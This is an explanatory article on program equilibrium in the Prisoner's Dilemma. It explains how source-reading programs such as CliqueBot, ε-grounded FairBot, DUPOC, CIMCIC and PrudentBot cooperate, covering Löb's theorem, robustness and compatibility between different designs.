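# Whether independently written cooperative programs cooperate with each other

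## Programs that read each other's code, and why checking for copies fails

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's source code and then picks an action. Game theorists study this setting because it gives an exact meaning to conditional promises such as "I will cooperate if you will", even between players who meet only once. In the standard example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, players who choose their own actions have a compelling reason to defect. Yet some pairs of programs cooperate, and neither player could have done better by submitting a different program. The oldest such program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it is of little use to two people who write their programs separately.

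### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners and the name, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. The payoffs, with player 1's first in each cell, are those that Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses:

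| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld gave an easy way to remember the payoffs. Each player can either raise their own payoff by 1 or raise the other player's by 3, and each cares only about their own.

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is better by 1 in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing their own choice alone. Both players then get 1, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated.

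Playing the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly can encourage cooperation, because a player can punish a defection in a later round. It does not help if both players know the number of rounds in advance, because they then have reason to defect in the last round, and therefore in each round before it. If there is only one round, any punishment has to happen at the same time as the defection.

### The program game

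In the program game each player $i$ submits a program $p_i$. Player 1's action is $p_1(p_2)$, the output of player 1's program when it receives the text of player 2's program as input, and player 2's action is $p_2(p_1)$. The payoffs then come from the table above:

$$u_i\big(p_1(p_2),\; p_2(p_1)\big)$$

If the programs use random numbers, $u_i$ is an expected payoff. Each program receives the other's text as input, but not the action the other has chosen. It can be written to search that text for a word, run it, try to prove something about it, or ignore it. The programs that ignore it are CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. If these were the only programs available, the program game would be the same as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

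A program that runs forever never picks an action, so the rules have to cover that case. Oesterheld assumes either that all programs halt or that a program that doesn't halt counts as playing a default action, such as defection. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, so every program halts. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Howard (1988) limits either the time or the number of steps.

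Many of the interesting programs also need their own source code, for comparison or to pass on to a simulated opponent. The simplest solution is for the game to give each program its own text along with the opponent's, as Oesterheld does. The game doesn't have to do this, because a program can be a quine, which reproduces its own text without reading it from anywhere. Howard printed a 37-line BASIC program that uses this trick. It consists of instructions followed by a stored copy of those instructions. The program first checks that the opening part of the opponent's text matches the stored lines. It then goes through the stored lines again and checks that the rest of the opponent's text repeats them with the word DATA in front of each. Apart from a closing END, these two parts make up the whole program, so only a copy of it passes.

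Tennenholtz calls a Nash equilibrium of the program game a program equilibrium. It is a pair of programs where neither author can gain by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. Two DefectBots form one, since no program earns more than 1 against DefectBot. The program game therefore keeps the bad equilibrium of the original game, and the hope is to find better ones as well.

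### Cooperate with Copies

The program that started the literature is short:

```
Cooperate with Copies (opponent's text, own text):
    if opponent's text = own text:
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

Some writers call it CliqueBot. When both authors submit it, both comparisons succeed and each author gets 3. If one author submits any other program, the comparison fails and Cooperate with Copies defects. The deviating author then gets 1 if the new program defects, 0 if it cooperates, and something in between if it randomises. All of these are less than 3, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The argument covers every possible deviation because Cooperate with Copies defects against any program whose text differs from its own.

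The dominance argument is still valid, but it no longer applies here because it compares cooperating with defecting while the other player's action stays fixed. An author who changes their program also changes the other program's input, and with it the other player's action.

Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds the copy-checker to the same payoff table as a third strategy. These are the payoffs to the author of the program on the left:

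| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against Cooperate with Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Cooperate with Copies** | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Among these three, Cooperate with Copies never does worse than DefectBot, and it does better when it meets itself. Howard made the same point with an imaginary tournament in which five identical copy-checkers and five identical defectors each play every other program once. With his slightly different payoffs (2 for mutual cooperation, 3 for a lone defector), each copy-checker scores 13 points and each defector 9. With the payoffs used here, the scores would be 17 and 9.

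Several people found this program independently. R. Preston McAfee described it in 1984 in the unpublished article *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Howard published it in 1988 and says in a closing note that he learned of McAfee's article only as his own paper was going to print. Howard was trying to make sense of Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument that two fully rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, so each should cooperate. The similarity between the players is vague in that argument, but a machine can check it if the players are programs. Ariel Rubinstein presented the program again in a 1998 book, and Tennenholtz did so in 2004 with software agents on the Internet in mind. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use.

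Rubinstein and Tennenholtz also proved a much more general result, a "folk theorem" for program games. In Tennenholtz's version, a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by mixing their actions independently, provided that each player gets at least as much as the others could hold them to. The proof again has every player submit the same text, which assigns each of them a part and punishes anyone whose text differs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always secure 1, so the theorem covers (3, 3), but it also covers an arrangement in which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time, for expected payoffs of 1.5 and 3.5.

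### How the comparison breaks

This works only if both authors submit exactly the same text. Howard saw this problem and gave an example. If someone adds extra spaces to one line of his BASIC program and makes the same change in the stored copy, the new program recognises itself as well as the old one did. Each version cooperates with its own copies, but the two versions defect against each other.

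In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives an example in which two authors write the same rule in different words. One writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". Each program compares the other's text with its own, finds a difference and defects, so each author gets 1.

A different programming language has the same effect, if the game accepts more than one. Tennenholtz avoids this by assuming that everyone has agreed on a language, which already takes some coordination before the game begins. Howard wrote his program in BASIC, and Tennenholtz wrote his in a small language of his own, with a line that begins "IF P1 = P2". If they had submitted these programs to the same game, both programs would have defected, even though the two men had the same idea and both wanted to cooperate.

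As Filan points out, the two versions in Oesterheld's example differ in behavior as well as text, so it isn't quite right to call them the same program and look for a comparison that ignores the differences in text. The first cooperates with the first text and defects against the second, and the second does the reverse, because the word "own" refers to a different text in each. Checking for copies can also fail when two programs do behave identically. Nakayama proves that for any copy-checker there is another program, with a different text, that gives the same response to every opponent. That program cooperates with the original copy-checker, since the copy-checker cooperates with itself, but the copy-checker defects because the texts differ. The player who submitted the second program gets 0, which is worse than either player gets when two ordinary versions meet. Someone could produce such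 a program by accident, by adding a space to one of Howard's instructions and forgetting to add it to the stored copy.

None of this matters if the programmers can talk to each other, because they can agree to submit the same program. It matters when people write their programs at different times or without knowing of each other, and even more when the programs have other work to do besides playing a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

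### Two communities

The cost is easy to compute. Suppose that half of all authors use one version of Cooperate with Copies and the other half use another, and that authors meet at random. An author meets their own version half the time and gets 3, and meets the other version half the time and gets 1:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 = 2$$

An author whose version has a share $s$ of the population expects a payoff of $1 + 2s$. With two versions of equal size, everyone expects 2, although a single shared version would give everyone 3. With ten versions of equal size, everyone expects 1.2. If every author has a private version, everyone expects 1, the same as in a world of DefectBots.

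No author can fix this alone. In a large population with an even split, switching from one version to the other still yields 2, and submitting any third text yields at most 1, because both communities defect against it. A program that cooperates with both versions would get 0 in every meeting while the others got 4, because neither version would recognise it. If one community is larger, its members do better (2.2 against 1.8 at a split of 60 to 40), so authors who can see what others submit have a reason to move to the larger one, but authors who write independently cannot tell which one that is.

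### Looser comparisons of text

Howard suggested that a program could compare less of the text, looking only at the subroutine that the opponent uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperating if it is identical to its own. Nakayama lets a program cooperate with a whole family of texts, such as all those made by adding redundant instructions to a common ancestor. Members of the family can recognise each other, so they all cooperate. This handles many accidental differences, but somebody has to fix the family in advance, and programs from different families still defect against each other. The family also cannot be defined as all programs that behave in a given way, because by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves that way. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, likewise note that it is in general undecidable whether two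 programs are equivalent in what they do.

A comparison can also be too loose. Filan took part in a tournament of such programs in which many entrants searched the opponent's code for text that was supposed to signal cooperation. Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament, around 2014, in which programs searched each other for particular words; as he remembers it, the winner contained the right words and defected anyway. Howard mentions that biologists discuss a similar weakness under the name "green-beard effect". A gene that gives its carriers a visible label and makes them kind to others with the label can be exploited by mutants that have the label without the kindness. An exact copy-checker is safe from this because its label is the entire program, but it defects against almost everyone, including nearly all the people who would have liked to cooperate.

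Later authors wrote programs that look at what the opponent does instead of comparing texts, either by running the opponent's program or by proving theorems about it. An extra space in the opponent's code makes no difference to such programs. But a program that simulates its opponent has little in common with one that searches for proofs. The trouble with the two communities could therefore return, this time because of different designs instead of different spacing. Do programs with these different designs cooperate with each other?

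## Four cooperative programs and how each cooperates with its own copy

ε-grounded FairBot runs the opponent's program, while DUPOC, CIMCIC and PrudentBot search for proofs about it. All four cooperate with their own copies. The payoffs are still 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 if only one player defects.

### ε-grounded FairBot

The obvious way to reward cooperation is to run the opponent's program and do whatever it does:

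```
Copy the Opponent (opponent's text, own text):
    return opponent(own text)
```

This program cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. It would also work if its author had to submit first, as Oesterheld points out in the interview with Filan, because the other author would know they were facing a copier and would want to submit a program that cooperates. But if both authors submit it, player 1's program runs player 2's program, which runs player 1's program, and so on, and none of these runs ever returns an action. If the rules treat a program that never halts as defecting, both authors get 1. The instruction to copy the opponent also doesn't determine the outcome, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy it.

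Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed this with one extra step:

```
ε-grounded FairBot (opponent's text, own text):
    with probability ε:
        return Cooperate
    return opponent(own text)
```

Here ε is a small positive number such as 0.01. Cooperate is the program's grounding action, meaning the action it takes without examining the opponent. Jessica Taylor had already described a similar program, NicerBot. It also cooperates with probability ε. Otherwise it cooperates with the same probability as the opponent, and it gets that probability from an idealised oracle instead of running the opponent's program.

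Suppose both authors submit ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.01. Player 1's program cooperates immediately with probability 0.01. Otherwise it simulates player 2's program, which in turn either cooperates immediately or simulates player 1's program. The chance that this chain contains exactly $n$ simulations is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\,\varepsilon$$

The average number of simulations is $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, or 99 in this example. The chain could go on for a very long time, but it ends with probability 1, and it can only end when some program takes the grounding action, which is to cooperate. The program simulating that one copies the cooperation, and so on back up to the program that player 1 submitted. Player 2's program goes through a separate chain, usually of a different length, which also ends in cooperation, so both authors get 3.

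So ε affects how long the programs take to cooperate, but not whether they do. If the grounding action were Defect, every chain would end in defection. The two programs can use different values of ε, and Oesterheld notes that one value can be zero, because one grounded program is enough to stop the chain.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and then copies the opponent's last move. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes the chain of simulations as a simulated repeated game. The deepest simulation is the first round, and each program above it has access only to the round before its own.

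Could an author do better than 3 against ε-grounded FairBot? Ideally, a cheating program would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. But it receives the same input in both cases, namely the text of ε-grounded FairBot, so it has no way of telling them apart. What it can do is randomise. Suppose it cooperates with probability $q$ whenever it runs. Then ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)q$. With these payoffs, an author gains 1 by defecting and 3 if the other player cooperates, so the cheating author expects

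$$(1-q) + 3\,[\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)q] \;=\; 1 + 3\varepsilon + (2 - 3\varepsilon)\,q$$

A program that always defects has $q = 0$ and gets $1 + 3\varepsilon$, which is 1.03 if ε = 0.01. If ε is below 2/3, the payoff increases with $q$ and reaches 3 when the program always cooperates. If ε is 2/3, every choice of $q$ gives 3. If ε is higher, a program that always defects gets more than 3, such as 3.4 when ε = 0.8. This is why Oesterheld requires ε to be at most 2/3.

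Oesterheld states the bound for this payoff table, but a similar calculation works for others. Game theorists usually write $T$ for the payoff of a lone defector (the "temptation"), $R$ for mutual cooperation (the "reward"), $P$ for mutual defection (the "punishment") and $S$ for a lone cooperator (the "sucker's payoff"), with $T > R > P > S$. Always defecting against ε-grounded FairBot yields $T$ with probability ε and $P$ otherwise, so it doesn't pay if

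$$\varepsilon T + (1-\varepsilon)P \le R, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \varepsilon \le \frac{R-P}{T-P}$$

With the payoffs used here, this is (3 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 2/3.

If $T + S$ is greater than $R + P$, defecting occasionally can be better than always defecting. With $T = 5$, $R = 3$, $P = 1$ and $S = 0$, the formula gives a bound of 1/2, but if ε = 0.4, a program that cooperates 90% of the time expects about 3.01, which is more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. In such games ε must also be at most $(2R - S - T)/(R - S)$, which is 1/3 in this example. Both formulas give 2/3 for the payoffs used here. A small ε satisfies both bounds but requires more simulations.

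A small ε also limits the loss against DefectBot. ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε and gets 0 when it does, so its expected payoff is 1 − ε instead of 1.

### DUPOC and Löb's theorem

DUPOC stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It never runs the opponent:

```
DUPOC (opponent's text, own text):
    if PA proves "opponent(DUPOC) = Cooperate":
        return Cooperate
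    return Defect
```

PA is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so PA can also prove things about what a program does and about what PA itself proves. Vladimir Slepnev came up with the idea in an unpublished draft, and Barasz, Christiano and colleagues published it under the name FairBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). No algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof, so a runnable version has to stop searching at some maximum proof length, but the explanation is simpler without that limit.

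In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, over several presentations, what DUPOC does when it meets its copy. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that DUPOC's proof search would fail and it would defect. The most common reason they gave was that the proof would have to be infinitely long, because DUPOC would have to prove that its copy finds a proof that DUPOC finds a proof that the copy finds a proof, and so on.

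In fact the two programs cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. Write $\vdash P$ if PA proves the statement $P$, and write $\Box P$ for the statement "there is a proof of $P$ in PA", which PA can itself express. Löb's theorem is

$$\text{if } \vdash \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then } \vdash P$$

In words: if PA can prove that $P$ would be true if it were provable, then PA can prove $P$.

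Löb's theorem implies that PA can prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$ only for statements P that it can prove anyway. This may look odd, because whatever has a proof should be true, so one would expect PA to prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$ for every statement, including false ones. If P is the false statement 0 = 1, then $\Box P \rightarrow P$ amounts to the claim that PA has no proof of 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only if it can also prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the theorem that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

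Now let $P$ be the statement "DUPOC cooperates with DUPOC".

1. If there is a proof of $P$, DUPOC's search succeeds and it returns Cooperate, which makes $P$ true. This follows directly from the program's text, so PA can prove it: $\vdash \Box P \rightarrow P$.
2. By Löb's theorem, $\vdash P$.
3. A proof of $P$ therefore exists. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues call it "a tidy logical accident" that the two programs are the same here, and they give a second proof that doesn't rely on it. Let $A$ be "program 1 cooperates with program 2" and let $B$ be "program 2 cooperates with program 1". Program 2 cooperates if it finds a proof of $A$, and program 1 cooperates if it finds a proof of $B$, so PA proves

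$$\Box A \rightarrow B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Box B \rightarrow A$$

Anyone who has a proof of "$A$ and $B$" can get a proof of each half from it. It follows that

$$\vdash \Box(A \wedge B) \rightarrow (A \wedge B)$$

and Löb's theorem gives $\vdash A \wedge B$. Nothing in this argument requires the texts to match.

The audience's argument goes wrong because it assumes that a proof about the two searches has to reproduce them, one inside the other. A proof can instead talk about whether another proof exists without writing it out. Löb's theorem itself relies on this. Its usual proof uses a sentence $\Psi$ that refers to itself and says "if $\Psi$ is provable, then $P$". A technique that goes back to Gödel makes it possible to write such sentences in PA. The argument then goes as follows:

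1. Suppose that $\Psi$ is provable. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so PA can also prove that $\Psi$ is provable. Combining this with $\Psi$ gives a proof of $P$. So if $\Psi$ is provable, then $P$ is provable.
2. The assumption of the theorem is that if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true. So if $\Psi$ is provable, then $P$ is true.
3. The last sentence is exactly what $\Psi$ says, so PA has now proved $\Psi$.
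4. Since $\Psi$ is provable, $P$ follows from step 2.

The proof is finite and fairly short. It uses DUPOC's text only at step 2, where a proof of cooperation has to lead to cooperation. Critch and colleagues concede that the proof may not be very satisfying, because it's hard to relate $\Psi$ to anything the programs are doing. They conjecture that there is a more direct proof, which begins with the statement that it is itself a proof of $P$.

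The skeptics are right that mutual defection sounds just as consistent as mutual cooperation. If neither program found a proof, both would defect, and neither would have made a mistake. Which outcome occurs depends on what the programs try to prove. Oesterheld explains in the interview that the proof would work equally well with the labels "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. Swapping them gives CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), and Critch and colleagues prove that two copies of it defect. Filan suggests thinking of the search as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which case the programmer has to set up the good prophecy and not the bad one. With ε-grounded FairBot, the programmer makes the same choice by picking the grounding action.

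DUPOC cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. If PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, no program can defect against DUPOC while DUPOC cooperates. The other author therefore gets 3 if DUPOC cooperates and at most 1 if it doesn't, so nobody can gain by switching away from a copy of DUPOC. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also assumes that its proof system is sound when it derives cooperation between the two copies. Soundness is needed for the protection against defectors but not for this derivation, since the programs cooperate as soon as a proof exists.

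### CIMCIC

Critch and colleagues also introduced a program that searches for a weaker statement. CIMCIC stands for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent":

```
CIMCIC (opponent's text, own text):
    if PA proves "if CIMCIC(opponent) = Cooperate,
                  then opponent(CIMCIC) = Cooperate":
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

It is much easier to see why this program cooperates with its copy, because the argument doesn't need Löb's theorem. If the opponent is also CIMCIC, the statement becomes "if CIMCIC cooperates with CIMCIC, then CIMCIC cooperates with CIMCIC." Any statement of the form "if $P$, then $P$" has a trivial proof, so each program finds it and cooperates.

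When two versions have different texts, the halves are no longer identical, but the earlier argument still works. A proof that both programs cooperate would also give each program the implication it searches for, so both would cooperate. PA can therefore prove that if mutual cooperation is provable, it happens. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that both programs cooperate. Critch and colleagues use this kind of argument, with limits on proof length, even for two identical copies.

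In logic, "if $X$, then $Y$" is true whenever $X$ is false. CIMCIC is supposed to defect against DefectBot, which makes "if CIMCIC cooperates, then DefectBot cooperates" true. It might seem that CIMCIC could then prove this implication and cooperate with DefectBot by mistake.

CIMCIC can't be made to cooperate with a program that defects against it, unless PA proves something false. DefectBot never cooperates, so against DefectBot the implication "if CIMCIC cooperates, its opponent cooperates" just means that CIMCIC defects. If PA proved this, CIMCIC would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the proved statement false. So if PA proves only true statements, CIMCIC defects against DefectBot, but PA cannot prove that it does. The same reasoning protects CIMCIC against every other opponent. If CIMCIC cooperates, the implication is true, so the opponent cooperates too. As with DUPOC,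 the other author can get 3 but no more.

### PrudentBot and the stronger proof system

ε-grounded FairBot, DUPOC and CIMCIC all cooperate with CooperateBot. Their authors get 3 from that meeting, although they could have had 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to get the extra point. This is the version that Oesterheld uses in his 2022 note:

```
PrudentBot with threshold θ (opponent's text, own text):
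    if PA proves "opponent(PrudentBot) = Cooperate"
       and PA+1 proves "opponent(DefectBot) = Defect
                        with probability at least θ":
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

Like DUPOC, PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. It also requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. PrudentBot's author gets 4 and CooperateBot's author gets 0.

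In the original version, the opponent has to defect against DefectBot. Oesterheld added the threshold θ because some opponents randomise. For example, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so nobody can prove that it always defects.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to prove that its own copy defects against DefectBot. The copy would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates. But PA proves that DefectBot defects, so PA would then be inconsistent. The axiom rules this out, so PA+1 proves that the copy defects.

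The last step assumes that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, and PrudentBot would cooperate with everyone. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it can complete the proof. The search about DefectBot has to use a stronger system than the search about PrudentBot itself. If both used PA, PrudentBot would find no proof that its copy defects against DefectBot, and the two copies would defect against each other. If both used PA+1, the proof would need the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove.

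With that settled, the rest is like the proof for DUPOC. Let $A$ be "PrudentBot cooperates with PrudentBot". PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot with certainty, which satisfies any threshold. PA can check that proof, even though it couldn't have produced it from its own axioms. PA therefore knows that the condition about DefectBot holds, and the only thing left is a proof of $A$:

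$$\vdash \Box A \rightarrow A$$

PA proves $A$ by Löb's theorem, so both copies cooperate and each author gets 3. Two versions with different values of θ also cooperate, since neither randomises. Like DUPOC, PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with it, so the other author can't get more than 3 against it either.

Testing how the opponent treats DefectBot seems like an indirect way for PrudentBot to check whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot defected. In the interview, Oesterheld calls the DefectBot test "much more hacky" than checking this directly, and he and Filan consider a program that first searches for a proof of "if I defect, the opponent cooperates" and defects if it finds one. Oesterheld then notices that to prove its copy cooperates, the program would have to prove that the copy's first search fails. PA can never prove that a search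 in PA fails, because that would amount to proving PA's own consistency.

A theorem by Barasz and colleagues generalizes this. Suppose a program acts only on what PA can prove about the actions that it and its opponent take against each other. If PA proves that this program cooperates with DUPOC, then the program also cooperates with CooperateBot. This is because DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates back, which PA can also prove. PA then proves the same thing about DUPOC as about CooperateBot, that it cooperates with the program. To treat the two differently, the program has to check how they act against a third program, as PrudentBot does with DefectBot.

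It's less clear whether exploiting CooperateBot is a good idea. Barasz and colleagues think it is, and give the deliberately silly example of a person with a cold. The virus could have mutated into something worse but didn't, so it has technically cooperated, but nobody would feel obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

Oesterheld is more cautious about defecting against CooperateBot when its author knows this literature. Such an author might randomise between submitting CooperateBot and submitting a checker, a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot. Defecting against CooperateBot then gains 1 if the author submitted CooperateBot and loses 3 if the author submitted the checker, so it is worthwhile only if CooperateBot is more than three times as likely as the checker. In an actual tournament, Oesterheld would still mostly try to exploit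 CooperateBots, because he expects many entrants to submit programs that don't do anything useful and very few to submit elaborate schemes like this one.

### The four programs side by side

Each payoff goes to the author who submitted the program on the left. PrudentBot has the same three payoffs as Cooperate with Copies.

| Program | What it checks | Against a copy | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
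|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ε-grounded FairBot** | Simulates the opponent and copies its action, but cooperates without looking with probability ε | 3 | 3 | 1 − ε |
| **DUPOC** | Searches PA for a proof that the opponent cooperates with it | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **CIMCIC** | Searches PA for a proof that the opponent cooperates if CIMCIC does | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot with threshold θ** | Searches PA for a proof that the opponent cooperates with it, and PA+1 for a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ | 3 | 4 | 1 |

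## What it means for a program to be robust and for two programs to be compatible

Writers usually call ε-grounded FairBot, DUPOC, CIMCIC and PrudentBot robust, and Cooperate with Copies brittle. They use "robust" for several properties, including cooperating with one's own copy, treating programs that behave alike the same way however their code is written, and reaching mutual cooperation with programs of a different design. A program may have some of these properties but not others. Whether two programs form a Nash equilibrium is a separate question, and the answer depends on the pair.

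| Program | Cooperates with its copy | Treats programs that behave alike in the same way | Reaches mutual cooperation with another design | Forms an equilibrium with its copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate with Copies** | yes | no | no | yes |
| **CooperateBot** | yes | yes | yes | no |
| **DefectBot** | no | yes | no | yes |
| **ε-grounded FairBot** (ε at most 2/3) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

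Only the notion in the last column is standard in game theory. In the February 2026 interview with Filan, Oesterheld says that "robust program equilibrium" is the title of one of his papers but not a solution concept (a formal rule for picking out certain outcomes of a game, such as Nash equilibrium). When he and his coauthors presented a later paper at a conference, a game theorist told them it was strange that nobody had formalised the idea.

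"Robust" has slightly different meanings in different papers. For Barasz and colleagues, cooperation is robust if it doesn't require identical source code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) adds that robust equilibria exist between many pairs of programs, provided both programs follow a certain principle of fairness. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), still use the word informally, for programs that tolerate differences in syntax. Oesterheld separates robustness to the details of a program's text, such as an extra space, from robustness to the other author's choice of approach.

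Robustness can't require mutual cooperation with every program that cooperates with at least one other. Barasz and colleagues point out that for any program X, there is another program that cooperates with every program except X, so no program could meet that requirement.

### Behavior instead of text

What most of these authors have in mind is that a program should respond to what its opponent does and not to how the opponent's author wrote it. Barasz and colleagues turned this into a definition. Two programs X and Y are behaviorally equivalent if, for every opponent Z, PA proves that they act alike:

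$$\vdash\; X(Z) = \text{Cooperate} \;\leftrightarrow\; Y(Z) = \text{Cooperate}$$

A program is behavioral if PA proves that it takes the same action against any two equivalent opponents. Cooperate with Copies is not behavioral, because it defects against a differently written program that behaves exactly as it does. DUPOC, PrudentBot and TrollBot are behavioral. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. It defects against DUPOC, PrudentBot and a copy of itself, so a behavioral program need not be cooperative.

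The requirement that PA prove the equivalence matters. Consider an idealised program that defects if PA proves 0 = 1 and otherwise cooperates. If PA is consistent, this program always cooperates, just like CooperateBot. But PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the program cooperates, and DUPOC defects against it. ε-grounded FairBot, which copies what its opponent does, would cooperate with it.

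The words "for every opponent" cause more trouble. Differently worded copy-checkers don't behave alike, so a behavioral program may treat them differently. The same is true of programs that nobody would call brittle. Suppose a second version of DUPOC has an extra space, and an opponent cooperates only with the first version's exact text. The first version finds a proof that the opponent cooperates, so it cooperates, while the second finds no proof and defects. The two versions are therefore not equivalent under the definition.

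The definition also groups together programs that one might want to distinguish. JustBot, another program from the same paper, cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DUPOC. DUPOC uses the same condition, so the two programs act alike against every opponent. But their texts differ, and the opponent that cooperates only with DUPOC's text defects against JustBot. JustBot still cooperates, so its author gets 0, whereas DUPOC's author would get 3.

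Both problems come from opponents that look at a program's text. Filan suggested that a definition might be recursive, starting from one simple, clearly impartial program and judging other programs by how they act towards programs that have already qualified.

Barasz and colleagues' "modal agents" have roughly this structure. A modal agent of rank 0 acts only on what is provable about its opponent's action against it. CooperateBot, DefectBot and DUPOC all have rank 0. An agent of higher rank may also use proofs about how its opponent treats modal agents of lower rank, as PrudentBot does with DefectBot. Modal agents may also use proofs about their own actions, so CIMCIC counts as one. When two modal agents meet, the outcome depends only on the logical conditions in their code. A modal agent therefore can't distinguish the two versions of DUPOC or exploit JustBot.

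The two copy-checkers are also indistinguishable to modal agents, but this doesn't help their authors. Each defects against every modal agent, exactly as DefectBot would, so its willingness to cooperate with copies of itself never affects how it plays against them.

### Simulationist programs

Cooper and colleagues give a similar definition for programs that run their opponents. They treat each program as a deterministic procedure that takes the other programs and a sequence of random numbers as input. A program is simulationist if it uses the other programs only by running them, and if every program it gives them as input was either submitted in the game or is itself simulationist.

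CooperateBot and DefectBot are simulationist because they don't run anything. ε-grounded FairBot qualifies because it uses the opponent only by running it on a submitted program, ε-grounded FairBot itself. Since DefectBot is simulationist, a program could also first check what its opponent does against DefectBot by running it, much as PrudentBot checks by looking for a proof. Cooperate with Copies doesn't qualify, and neither does DUPOC, which needs the opponent's text to prove things about it. Duclaux and colleagues remark that a successful simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does, so the two approaches are closely related, but neither definition covers both.

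A simulationist program may feed only certain programs to its opponent, because otherwise it could respond to details of the opponent's text without reading it. Cooper and colleagues explain this with a program that never reads its opponent's text but runs the opponent against a text-checker. Suppose the text-checker cooperates if the text it receives has an even number of semicolons, and otherwise defects. If the opponent is ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.01, it will almost always run the text-checker on its own text and copy the result. It therefore always cooperates if its text has an even number of semicolons, but cooperates only 1% of the time if the number is odd. The program that ran this test can then treat two versions of ε-grounded FairBot differently because of a semicolon.

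The defence that this program responds only to behavior, because the two versions act differently towards the text-checker, isn't available in a game with three players. Player 1's program can run player 2's program while putting a text-checker in its own place. If player 2's program is written to run that text-checker on player 3's program and a stored reference text, the text-checker can test whether the two are identical, and player 2's program passes the answer back through its action. Player 1's program can then distinguish between two versions of player 3's program that give the same output on every input. The definition keeps text-checkers out by requiring simulated inputs to be simulationist as well.

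### Compatible, and compatible in equilibrium

Two programs are compatible if both cooperate when they meet. They are compatible in equilibrium if each is also a best response to the other, which means that neither author could have earned more with a different program.

ε-grounded FairBot and CooperateBot are compatible, and both authors get 3. CooperateBot's author has no reason to change anything, because no program gets more than 3 against ε-grounded FairBot. The other author could switch to DefectBot and get 4, so the pair isn't an equilibrium.

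This can't happen between the four designs of the previous section, since no author gets more than 3 against any of them (with ε at most 2/3). As Oesterheld notes, if two of them cooperate with each other, both authors get the most they could. So for these programs, compatibility implies compatibility in equilibrium, and it is enough to check whether both cooperate.

Two copy-checkers are compatible exactly when they have the same text, so if A is compatible with B, and B with C, then A is compatible with C.

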